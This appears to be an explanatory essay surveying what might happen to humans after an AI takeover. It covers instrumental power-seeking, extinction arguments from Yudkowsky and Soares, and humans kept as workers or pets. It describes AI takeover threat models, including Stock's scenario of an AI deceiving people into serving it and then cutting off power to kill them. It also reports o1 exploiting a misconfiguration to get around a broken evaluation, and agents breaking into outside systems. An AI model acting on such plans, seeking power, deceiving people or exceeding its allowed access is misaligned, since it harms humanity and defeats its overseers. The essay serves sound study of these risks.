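# What would happen to humans after an AI takeover: destroyed, used, kept as pets, treated as equals or left alone

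## What a takeover is and which outcomes people imagine

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize control of the world from humans. Most writing about it concerns how likely it is and how to prevent it. Writers disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. Some expect extinction. Others expect humans to work for the machines, live somewhat like pets, deal with the machines as legal equals, or be left alone while the machines do something else.

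By autumn 2026 the risk of an AI takeover had become a subject for general news. CBS News covered it on television in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported a ten-year estimate by a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. In November Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in Toronto that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) cites his September estimate of a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over a three-year period, which is lower than the speech might suggest. He calls any such number a subjective opinion.

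### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

The AI in these arguments is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* quotes a very similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) cautions against picturing intelligence as a single scale on which machines will one day pass humans. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. Russell expects that by the time one system has mastered every branch of thinking, it will already be far ahead of humans in many of them.

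Taking over is a matter of power, which Russell defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which publishes the Toronto lectures, similarly defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would have as little chance as one person trying to stop the US military.

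*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a narrower definition. The AIs must end up with effectively all power. They must be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those their developers intended, and the difference must be egregious. No other group of humans may control them, and they must not have got their power by paying or trading for it in deals that they largely keep. This definition excludes a general who conquers the world with obedient AIs, as well as AIs that buy most of the world under contracts they honour.

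Every takeover disempowers humans, but this can also happen gradually without one. In an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell described people handing over the work of offices, governments and universities to AI piece by piece, while their own abilities decline from lack of use. Humans survive in this scenario but no longer decide their own future, even though nobody seizes power from them.

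None of these definitions mentions death. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon after it if humans could not keep their environment habitable, but he treats this as a separate prediction. He says a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone lived. Redwood Research also separates the seizure of power from the number of deaths, and counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

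Redwood Research counts a person as dead if an AI has changed them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brain to approve of the AI. If this happened to everyone, humans would count as extinct even if their bodies were all healthy. A person who willingly becomes an upload, a digital copy of their brain that runs on a computer, does not count as dead, even if their body is gone. Nor does it count as extinction if humans, properly informed, choose to come to an end.

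### Why an AI would want power at all

Russell thinks a machine could turn against its makers without becoming conscious or malicious. Developers give a system a fixed objective but specify it imperfectly, and a sufficiently competent system then achieves what they specified rather than what they wanted. He compares this to stories about a genie, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two.

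Greater intelligence would fix some of this. In an example from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reported in Financial Express' *Bill Gates warns of ‘billion deaths’*, someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide that getting rid of people is the easiest way, whereas a much smarter one would understand that its creators did not want that. It could still understand their wishes without sharing them, just as a tax lawyer can know what the legislature intended and still look for a loophole.

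This rests on the general claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Intelligence makes an agent better at reaching its goals but does not choose them. An AI "values" something, in this sense, if its choices systematically favour it, whether or not the AI feels anything. The claim is most familiar as a warning. Sečkár's *Bude nás AI nenávidieť, alebo nás iba nechá zomrieť hladom?*, a Slovak opinion piece, credits it to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and concludes that an AI could endanger people without hating them, since it might have no need of them. Such an AI would be indifferent to humans, neither valuing nor disliking them, and would treat them like any other fact about the world.

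Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* starts from the same premise, that equally intelligent beings can have entirely different aims or none, and concludes that there is little reason to expect a superintelligent AI to want dominion. The essay traces selfishness and aggression to natural selection, and likens AI development to dog breeding, in which humans choose which animals reproduce and select against those that bite. Rafizadeh also hopes that very high intelligence might favour kindness. This is possible if goals are independent of intelligence, but not guaranteed. His evidence is that the cleverest people he meets are often among the kindest, which fits poorly with the article's own warning against projecting human patterns onto machines.

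Independence alone therefore favours neither side. The pessimist also needs a premise about instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it helps achieve another goal. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* compares them to the reasons people have for wanting money. People want different things, but nearly all of them want some money because it helps them get those things. Similarly, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire computing power and other resources, to protect itself from interference, and to prevent anyone from rewriting its goals or switching it off, since it cannot finish its task if it is no longer running.

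This is a fair reply to the argument from dogs. Human Progress proposes that developers breed AIs without any self-preservation instinct, and that may well be worth doing. But an AI with a task has a reason to stay switched on even without the instinct, and if it is clever enough to plan, it can work that reason out for itself. Developers would have to breed an AI that sees the reason and does not act on it, or one whose goals include letting people stop it.

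Still, not every goal gives an AI a reason to take power, and the strength of the reasons varies. Redwood Research points out that an impatient AI, one that cares much more about this month than about the far future, would gain less from a takeover and be more willing to accept a deal. Some AIs might dislike change, or have no interest in industrial expansion, the rapid growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers on Earth and then in space. An instrumental reason to take power also doesn't settle how the AI would treat humans afterwards, a gap that tends to get little attention in these arguments. Once the AI has power, humans can no longer switch it off, so we have to work out again whether living humans would help, hinder or make no difference to its goals.

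### The gorilla comparison

Russell's best-known illustration of life after that point concerns gorillas. In a passage that Transpolitica reproduces, he writes that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human line some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." Campanella (2024) retells the comparison and adds that gorillas ended up in this position because another species became more capable, not because they grew weaker or stupider.

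Gorillas depend on humans in this way even when no one is cruel to them. Whether there are gorillas in a century depends on logging permits, park budgets and mineral prices, which gorillas can neither understand nor influence. This is true even in years when the parks are well funded and staffed. Russell asks whether humans can avoid being in the same position with respect to machines.

The comparison leaves open how the more capable party would treat the other. Humans have wiped out some animals, and they farm cattle, dote on dogs and ignore most beetles. In an interview summarised in NTV's *Bill Gates'ten yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that if people lose control, they will be to AI what cats and dogs are to people. Pets depend on humans just as gorillas do, but they live more comfortably. Legal equality is the only imagined outcome with no model in the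 animal kingdom, since no animal has ever negotiated an agreement.

The number of humans who survive is a further complication. Transpolitica remarks that humans do not make it a priority to support eight billion gorillas. A species can survive in a few reserves with only a small fraction of the individuals who might otherwise have lived, and a person asking about an AI takeover presumably wants to know what would happen to the individuals.

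The objection in Human Progress is that natural selection made both gorillas and humans, whereas people design AI. Unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would come to want, AI developers have some say in what AI will want. This affects how likely humans are to end up in the gorilla's position, but hardly changes what that position is like.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The longest well-known list of possible endings is the set of twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. The scenarios cover the future of AI in general, including futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence, so most do not involve a takeover. The last column of the table applies Redwood Research's definition and is not part of Tegmark's scheme.

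| Scenario | Who holds power | How humans live | Follows a takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquerors | AI | They do not; the AI gets rid of them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | Yes |
| Zookeeper | AI | Some survive, feel like zoo animals and lament their fate | Yes |
| Descendants | AI | They make a graceful exit and regard the AIs as worthy heirs | Depends on how the AIs got power |
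| Benevolent dictator | AI | Under strict rules that most people think a good thing | Depends on whether developers intended it |
| Protector god | AI, mostly out of sight | Happily, with a feeling of control over their destiny | Depends on whether developers intended it |
| Gatekeeper | An AI blocks any rival superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can | With helper robots, while technology stands still | No |
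| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences | Side by side, under property rights | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads | Without property, on a guaranteed income | No |
| Enslaved god | The humans who confine the AI | Well or badly, as the controllers choose | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Under a ban on certain AI research | No |
| Reversion | Humans | Without modern technology, in the style of the Amish | No |
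| Self-destruction | Nobody | They die out by other means before superintelligence arrives | No |

Only two of the twelve scenarios plainly follow a takeover. Three others might, depending on how the AI gained power, which the scenarios don't specify. For example, developers might have built the benevolent dictator on purpose, or it might have seized power against their wishes and then governed well. Its subjects might find it hard to tell which had happened, and in the protector god scenario many people doubt that the AI exists.

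In the "Descendants" scenario, humans disappear, but by Redwood Research's test this is not extinction if they chose it with proper information. In Conn's summary, the AIs make humans see them as worthy successors. The choice may be free if the AIs do this by honest example, but if they do it by reshaping what people want, it is close to rewiring people's brains, which counts as death.

The list has no scenario in which humans work for the machines (in "Enslaved god", the AI serves humans) and none in which an AI takes power and then takes no interest in people. Equality under law appears only in futures without a takeover.

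### Five outcomes and what separates them

Five outcomes cover most of what people predict or fear will happen after a takeover. Three questions about the AI's motives and the humans' strength sort them fairly well.

| Outcome | Does the AI value humans for themselves? | Does it gain anything from living humans? | Can humans resist, or enforce an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | No, or too little to matter | No, or less than they cost | No |
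| Used | No | Yes: work, services or a reserve in case machines fail | No |
| Kept | Yes, roughly as an owner values a pet | Perhaps something to study | No |
| Equal | Not necessarily | Yes: trade and peace | Yes, by themselves or with help from other AIs |
| Left alone | No, or slightly | No | No |

Humans kept for their usefulness and humans kept as pets may live equally well for a time, but different events would endanger them. Useful humans would be at risk if machines could do their work with fewer resources, and pets would be at risk if their owners' affection for them changed. Equality is hard to place in the table because if humans can enforce an agreement, the AIs do not hold effectively all power. Either the takeover was incomplete, or something other than human strength keeps the agreement in force, such as rules that the AIs need among themselves.

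The first and last rows have almost the same answers. An AI that does not value humans, gains nothing from them and has nothing to fear from them might destroy them or might ignore them. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, asks whether people could face extermination if a machine deems them "useless or threatening", but only a threat is in itself a reason to kill. Humans, for example, have not exterminated most of the species they have no use for. The most obvious reason for an indifferent AI to kill people is that they take up room and consume energy, so sparing them may mean that the AI builds less, or later. Those who expect extinction and those who do not disagree in large part about how much the AI would lose by sparing humans, and whether even a very small concern for them would outweigh that loss.

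The word "resource" obscures this disagreement because it can mean two opposite things. Rafizadeh mentions the fear that a superintelligence would treat humanity "as an obstacle or a resource". Humans may be useful alive, for their labour, knowledge or company, which would give the AI a reason to feed them. Or they may be useful as matter, which would give it a reason to take them apart. Both can apply in turn, as when a farmer keeps a cow for milk and later slaughters it for beef. An AI might also want the resources humans use rather than their bodies. Sečkár has in mind the land, water and energy that now go into growing food, which an AI might prefer to use for data centres.

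## Destroyed: the case that an indifferent AI would kill everyone

The best-known argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They present it to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mainly in the fifth chapter, and answer questions about it in the chapter's online resources, *Its Favorite Things*. They don't mean the book's title as a certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

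Soares had already published a shorter version, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), on the forum LessWrong. It covers what an AI would do if it were truly indifferent to humans. Soares told commenters several times that he was not trying to show in the post that an AI would be indifferent, which takes a separate argument.

### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The AI does not value humans.
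2. It has at least one goal that more resources always serve better.
3. Humans and their habitat consist of resources that it can use.
4. Humans might build a rival AI if it leaves them alone.
5. Nothing stops it.

Therefore it kills everyone, or does something else that has the same effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares base the first premise on how companies make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, and they can't tell from the numbers what the system will pursue. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells the book's comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food. This gave people a sweet tooth, and they later invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. Similarly, an AI trained to please its users might acquire some odd preference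 that pleasing users happened to satisfy during training. With more power, it could find something else that satisfied the preference better.

The argument could still hold if either the premise about resources or the premise about rivals were false. Humans with nothing worth taking might still be dangerous, and harmless humans would still be living on useful land. This is why Soares calls the conclusion overdetermined. But the argument needs both its first and last premises, since people may live if the AI values humans in the right way or if something can stop it.

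A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the book's thesis unproven and says it depends on how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one. Someone asking about life after a takeover assumes that the AI is misaligned and that the overthrow succeeded. But a misaligned AI could still value people somewhat, so how hard alignment is remains an open question even after a takeover.

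One commenter objected that Soares writes as if there would be only one AI. Another replied that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humans out of the negotiations. Competition between AIs might be worse for humans than rule by a single one. Christiano commented that he thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster hardly changes how much the AIs can eventually obtain in total, but it may let one of them take a much larger share at another's expense. An AI at war would therefore have a stronger reason to strip the Earth quickly than an AI with no rivals.

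### Death as a by-product of industry

"We die as a side effect," Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking (*Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, 2025). The comparison is with how people treat great apes. Most people wish orangutans well, and some work hard to protect them, but people also clear their forests for timber and farmland. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about chimpanzees, which are endangered even though hardly anyone is trying to exterminate them.

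People who make this case argue that an AI could use both the asteroids and the Earth. They are answering the common objection that space is so large that an AI could mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. Humans already had plenty of land when they moved into the chimpanzees' forests, and they kept both. An AI would start with the Earth because its first factories would be there. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems might make the Earth uninhabitable on its way to them.

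An indifferent AI could kill everyone in more than one way. Soares mentions a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would freeze the Earth unless the AI let some light through. Christiano thinks it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate first. Factories and computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, so fast enough growth on the ground would eventually make the planet too hot for people, whatever the machines were producing.

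The by-product argument assumes little about the AI's psychology. The AI need not be hostile or have any interest in human bodies, but it must never find a reason to avoid killing people. A superintelligence would certainly know that people were dying, so it would have to judge that preventing this was not worth the delay or change of plan involved. The argument is therefore weaker if the AI could prevent the deaths with little disruption to its plans.

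### Death as material or fuel

In his most quoted sentence about an indifferent AI, Yudkowsky writes that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Soares extends the argument to all living things, which contain a lot of chemical energy. An AI that burned them could think faster or launch its space probes sooner. He expects the time saved to matter because the universe's expansion is steadily carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a probe launched earlier can reach more of them.

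Recalling a calculation he did years ago, he estimates that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Published data suggest about two and a half times. In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon and releases about 19 megajoules per kilogram when it burns. The biosphere therefore holds about 2 × 10²² joules, or 41 megajoules for each square metre of the Earth's surface, while an average square metre of ground receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day.

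The biosphere therefore contains about as much energy as two and a half days of sunlight, a quarter of the figure Soares remembered. Counting only the sunlight that falls on land, where nearly all the plants are, gives about seven days, which is closer to his figure.

An AI that covered the same land with solar panels would collect as much energy within weeks and could keep collecting more, whereas it can burn a forest only once. The Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares could accept all of this, because he thinks a truly indifferent AI would consider only whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to harvest, and forestry suggests that much of it does. But harvesting it would give the AI a head start of only days or weeks, which Christiano calls a rounding error next to the delay from keeping the planet habitable.

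Human bodies add almost nothing. According to the same biomass data, all people together contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, which would release less energy as fuel than the sunlight that reaches the ground in a minute. They weigh about 400 million tonnes, and mines already produce several times that much iron ore every year. The line about atoms is therefore a poor guide to what an AI would want from us. If it wanted anything, it would be the land we live on and the energy that supports us.

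### Death as a threat removed

An AI that needed none of this might still see humans as a threat, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might be able to compete with it. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to build everything so robustly that no later AI could threaten it, or to monitor people who are doing their best to evade monitoring.

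Another commenter disputed this, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive, and that the guards would only be more copies of machines the AI already used everywhere else.

The commenter seems to have the stronger argument, at least once the takeover is complete. Training today's most capable AI systems takes specialised chips and enormous data centres. If building a superintelligence does too, an AI with effectively all power could deny people both without killing anyone, much as a government can keep its citizens from enriching uranium. Soares might reply that humans are inventive and that even a small risk adds up over millions of years. But that is a reason to watch people closely, and a reason to kill them only if watching fails or takes too many resources.

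Humans pose a more serious threat to the AI during the takeover, when they still have armies and may still control the chip factories. Christiano thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a relatively weak AI to win, or it might make threats and carry them out to get humans to back down. A superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage would have much less reason to do either.

### Why being useful would not be enough

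In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." Even if an AI had some use for humans, as many people expect, it could replace them with machines that do the same thing with less land and energy. Usefulness would protect humans only if they were the best option available, and it would keep them free only if free humans were the best option.

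*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* illustrates this with an imaginary AI that loves symmetry. Yudkowsky and Soares chose symmetry because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty, so readers are less tempted to assume that good things will come with it. They have in mind the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected an AI with a taste for simplicity to love humans because humans are good at simplifying things. They also mention the company xAI, which hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity will want people around.

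An AI that valued symmetry could do better than keep today's humans alive. Humans are symmetrical from left to right, and they make car wheels, which are more symmetrical still, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical than a human, or into a factory that makes wheels faster than humans do. Even if human beings were the most symmetrical things by the AI's own peculiar standard, the people alive today would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so it would do better to clone the best specimen or engineer new ones. Keeping them in something like a warehouse would also take fewer resources than letting them move about freely.

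Egg farming follows the same pattern. Nobody has found a cheaper way to make an egg than to have a hen lay it, so farmers keep hens. But they keep them in conditions that hold down the cost per egg, and they have replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with birds that lay more. Some chickens bred for meat grow breasts so heavy that they can't walk. Any pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about them, not from the desire for eggs.

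There are also many more chickens alive today than a thousand years ago. Being useful protected chickens as a species, but it made many of their lives miserable. The efficiency claim is therefore most convincing as a reason to doubt that an AI that merely used humans would let them flourish. For humans to go extinct, the AI would also have to find something that replaces them altogether. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived and which survive largely because some people enjoy having them around. He expects cultured meat could do the same to cows.

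Narrow tasks already provide some evidence that machines can replace humans completely. In chess, a human and an AI working together play better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does by itself. They also argue that an AI would not value humans for the diversity of their views, because it could design many kinds of minds that differed from one another more than humans do and used less energy.

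This argument is persuasive as far as it goes, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to achieve some arbitrary goal involved eight billion contented people. But it shows only that the AI would lose something by keeping humans, not how much. My neighbour's garden shed is not the most efficient use of the land, yet it has stood there for years because nobody gains enough from pulling it down. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction therefore requires an AI that takes even very small gains and has no reason to forgo them.

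### Why the AI would not settle for less

They explain why they expect such an AI in their discussion of satisfied AIs, starting from human preferences. People want only enough oxygen to breathe, but a wish to improve the world has no such limit. Someone with both wishes will always have a use for more resources, because the unlimited wish remains after the limited one is met. An AI that came out of training with a hundred strange preferences would need only one unlimited preference for the same to be true of it.

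An AI might never finish even a goal that looks easy to complete. If its only goal were to paint one particular car red, it could paint the car, then spend more energy checking that it really is red, and then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. It might even prepare for aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

The addition is correct, but it shows only that the AI would prefer more to less. Devoting the last galaxy to guarding the car might increase the AI's confidence that the car is safe by a trillionth of a percent, and almost any opposing preference could outweigh one that weak. An AI with a hundred strange preferences also has a hundred chances to care about humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very few kinds of caring would help people.

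They also have an argument from training. Yudkowsky makes it in *The Sun is big*, a 2024 essay whose main example is o1, a model that OpenAI released that year. During a safety evaluation, o1 had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug kept the target computer from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the system running the test machines. It tried to repair the broken target, and when that failed, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text.

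Yudkowsky traces this to the way OpenAI trained the model. The company reinforced chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, which taught the model to notice its mistakes, go back and try other approaches. The same habits that solve hard problems also get a model past a broken test. He compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because it searches for winning moves, not because it feels any passion. One could build a version of Stockfish that gave away a pawn when a win was certain, but it would be more complicated. MIRI makes the stronger general claim that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as pursuing goals.

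Yet o1 stopped when it had the flag. Persistence is different from having a goal without limits. A plumber may try everything he knows to fix a leak and then go home without wanting to control the city's water supply. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations. The break-ins show that such persistence can now do harm outside a test, but not that those agents wanted unlimited resources or would have killed anyone to get them.

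If training did produce an AI with modest ambitions, Yudkowsky expects that its makers would replace it. If a model escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he thinks OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would continue, because a system that tries harder is always a little more profitable.

But profit can also favour restraint. A company that hires an agent to do its accounts wants it to work hard on the accounts and leave everything else alone, and an agent that breaks into a supplier's computers is a liability. However, customers can enforce only the limits they can observe, and they can't observe how an AI would behave if it had the power to take over the world. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that nobody has actually offered unambitious people the universe.

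Developers could also try to make an AI lazy. *Can we just make it lazy?* answers that a lazy person might be delighted to build a servant who loved work. A lazy AI could do the same, or could rewrite itself to be more energetic if that were the easiest way to finish a job. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* considers a more careful approach, penalising a system in training whenever it does more than a task requires. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce only a superficial change, which would not last as the AI grew smarter and began to modify itself. They think "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable plan than "push it a little, and don't build anything that pushes harder."

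The servant example applies to an AI that dislikes effort, but not to one that dislikes large changes to the world, whoever makes them, because such an AI would object to the servant's work as much as to its own. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could reliably train that attitude into an AI, and they may be right. But their claim about which plans remain stable at superhuman intelligence is a prediction about systems that nobody has yet been able to examine.

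### Would an AI need an evolved drive to dominate?

Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. It says people confuse intelligence with the desire for dominance because the two went together in the history of primates, where clever animals used their intelligence to gain social status. If this is right, the argument for extinction wrongly assumes that an AI would have the motives of a primate. Human Progress made the same objection in the essay that likened AI development to dog breeding.

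In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee from across the street. The robot will avoid trucks because it can't bring the coffee if it is destroyed, even though it feels no fear. Similarly, a chess program beats people without feeling competitive.

This reply works against the claim that only evolved creatures would seek power, because an AI that has goals and plans far enough ahead would have an instrumental reason to seek it. Boudry denies that AI will have many goals, and the subtitle of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* is "Spoiler: nothing much". This is easier to believe about a program that answers questions than about an agent that works on a task for days and gets around obstacles, and companies are deliberately building such agents.

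Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI will evolve after all, because competition between companies and armies amounts to natural selection among AI systems. He expects this to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, describe this as the claim that selection will give AIs the instincts for self-preservation, dominance and accumulation typical of evolved creatures. Human Progress grants that natural selection can act on software as well as animals, and that the market already weeds out unsuccessful AIs. But it maintains that AI is still domesticated, because humans decide which systems to develop and release. An animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral once it escapes and breeds as it likes.

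That is a useful test, but the reassurance may not last. If AI systems came to design and choose their successors with little human supervision, they would be feral by the essay's own definition. Competition would then favour the systems that acquired resources fastest, whether or not any of them had an instinct for it, just as a firm can expand at its rivals' expense without an inherited drive to do so.

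Domestication also has a weakness that Human Progress partly acknowledges. Dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. The essay quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". AI developers are in much the same position, since they select systems that behave helpfully when tested. Soares told Clearer Thinking that we should expect good behaviour in training both from an AI that cares about people and from one whose strange aims happen to coincide with theirs for now, so we can't tell from that behaviour which one we have.

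The essay's ideal is the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to the diners. An AI that accepted being switched off as cheerfully would be very unlikely to seize power. But if a takeover happens anyway, the breeding has failed in at least one important respect, and the victims would have to hope that it had still left the AI with some concern for them.

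## Used: humans as workers, servants or a reserve

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to replace humans with something more efficient, but the AI would have to build the replacement first. Today's AI systems depend on people to make their chips, repair the buildings that house them and operate the power stations that supply their electricity, so an AI that killed everyone now would soon stop working.

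### Until machines can maintain themselves

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines the end of this dependence as a milestone that people can forecast. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. To keep running, it would need robots to maintain the power supply and replace worn-out parts. To grow, it would also need robots to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years.

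In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra's and Lee's estimates differ by decades. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't widespread. He thinks it is much harder to build a robot that works for years without expensive repairs than one that can do a job once. A human hand, by comparison, has many touch sensors and heals after a cut.

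Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its technicians' heads. He thinks that if all such technicians vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with their machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a clever enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

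The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and even the number of humanoid robots is uncertain. *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (City News Service) cites one market research firm's count of nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year before. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's count of over 40,000 for China alone. Most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms, according to industry data in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

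City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoid robots that have jobs loading parts for a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They needed some 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year the robots loaded roughly 60,000 parts, which one skilled worker could have done in 250 hours, or a little more than six weeks. The article predicts that humanoids will be unable to do the welding, painting and wiring in car factories for at least another eight years. But robots in a Shanghai factory already plug memory cards into servers, the kind of computer that AI runs on.

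The growth rate of robot production may matter more than any of this. Chinese firms expect to ship about 62,500 humanoids in 2026. If production then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in about 11 years. At the growth rate in the lower count, it would take between four and five. Growth that fast seldom lasts, and 100 million robots with clumsy hands would not be enough to replace human workers. Still, these numbers make it hard to be sure that AI will need people in twenty years.

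Before robots can do everything, an AI might want more human labour than the economy uses today. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect a stage in which AI does the thinking and people do manual work under its direction. They estimate this could raise physical output about tenfold, because each worker would produce more, AI would run their organisations better, and people who lost office jobs would take manual ones. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also thinks a boom in robot building could at first draw more people into factories.

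Cotra and Lee picture these workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks a whole society could run this way a decade or more before robots could manage alone. He hopes people wouldn't accept it, but after a takeover they might have no choice. This scenario requires less speculation about technology than any other way machines might put humans to work.

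An AI's need for human workers would not necessarily protect everyone. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, around 1% of humanity, although those people also need farmers and doctors. The number should fall as machines take over more tasks. Cotra worries that once it reaches a few thousand, an AI could manage with a small group that it had coerced or won over. Lee thinks the remaining jobs will be too scattered for a small group to do. For example, when a robot gets stuck at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. As long as he is right, an AI could hardly kill most people without losing the ones it needed.

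### Servants who volunteer

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock says he thinks an AI would have no need to enslave anyone. He imagines a fairly dim AI considering how to use humans. Force might provoke a revolt, which the AI would win, but people could do some damage first with their nuclear weapons. Persuading them that the AI was serving them would be easier. They could then build it power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earths (messy work for a robot), carry phones wherever they go, and put it in charge of their weapons. Stock jokes that people already do all of this, quite cheaply, and that many of the brightest neglect their families to do it.

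People who work for their own reasons would probably cost an AI less than slaves, because they largely supervise themselves, whereas slaves need overseers. But engineers build data centres today for wages, and their employers do it for profit. Many would presumably stop if they found out that an AI was going to keep everything they built, so the AI would have to keep paying or deceiving them.

Humans would also stop being useful as servants once they had built robots to replace them. Stock, who doesn't expect doom himself, describes how an AI that no longer wanted humans could get rid of them. It would wait a century while they came to rely on it for everything, then switch itself off. Without power, water or transport, 95% of people would be dead within months, and the AI could later restart and hunt down the rest. The plan depends on people having already mass-produced robots and trained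 them to do everything humans do, because otherwise there would be nobody to repair the power stations when the AI came back.

### Bees, wolves and house cats

Humans could be useful to an AI without being ordered about or deceived. Humans could wipe out bees, which sometimes sting them, but protect them because they pollinate crops. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young. The wolves could easily eat the young but hunt rodents instead, and they may keep other predators away. Such arrangements are common in nature, even between animals that are dangerous to each other, so an AI might settle into one with humans. An AI that wanted a rare orchid, for instance, might find it easier to ask people to dig one up than to build robots to find it. It might even look after people it had no current use for, in case they became useful later.

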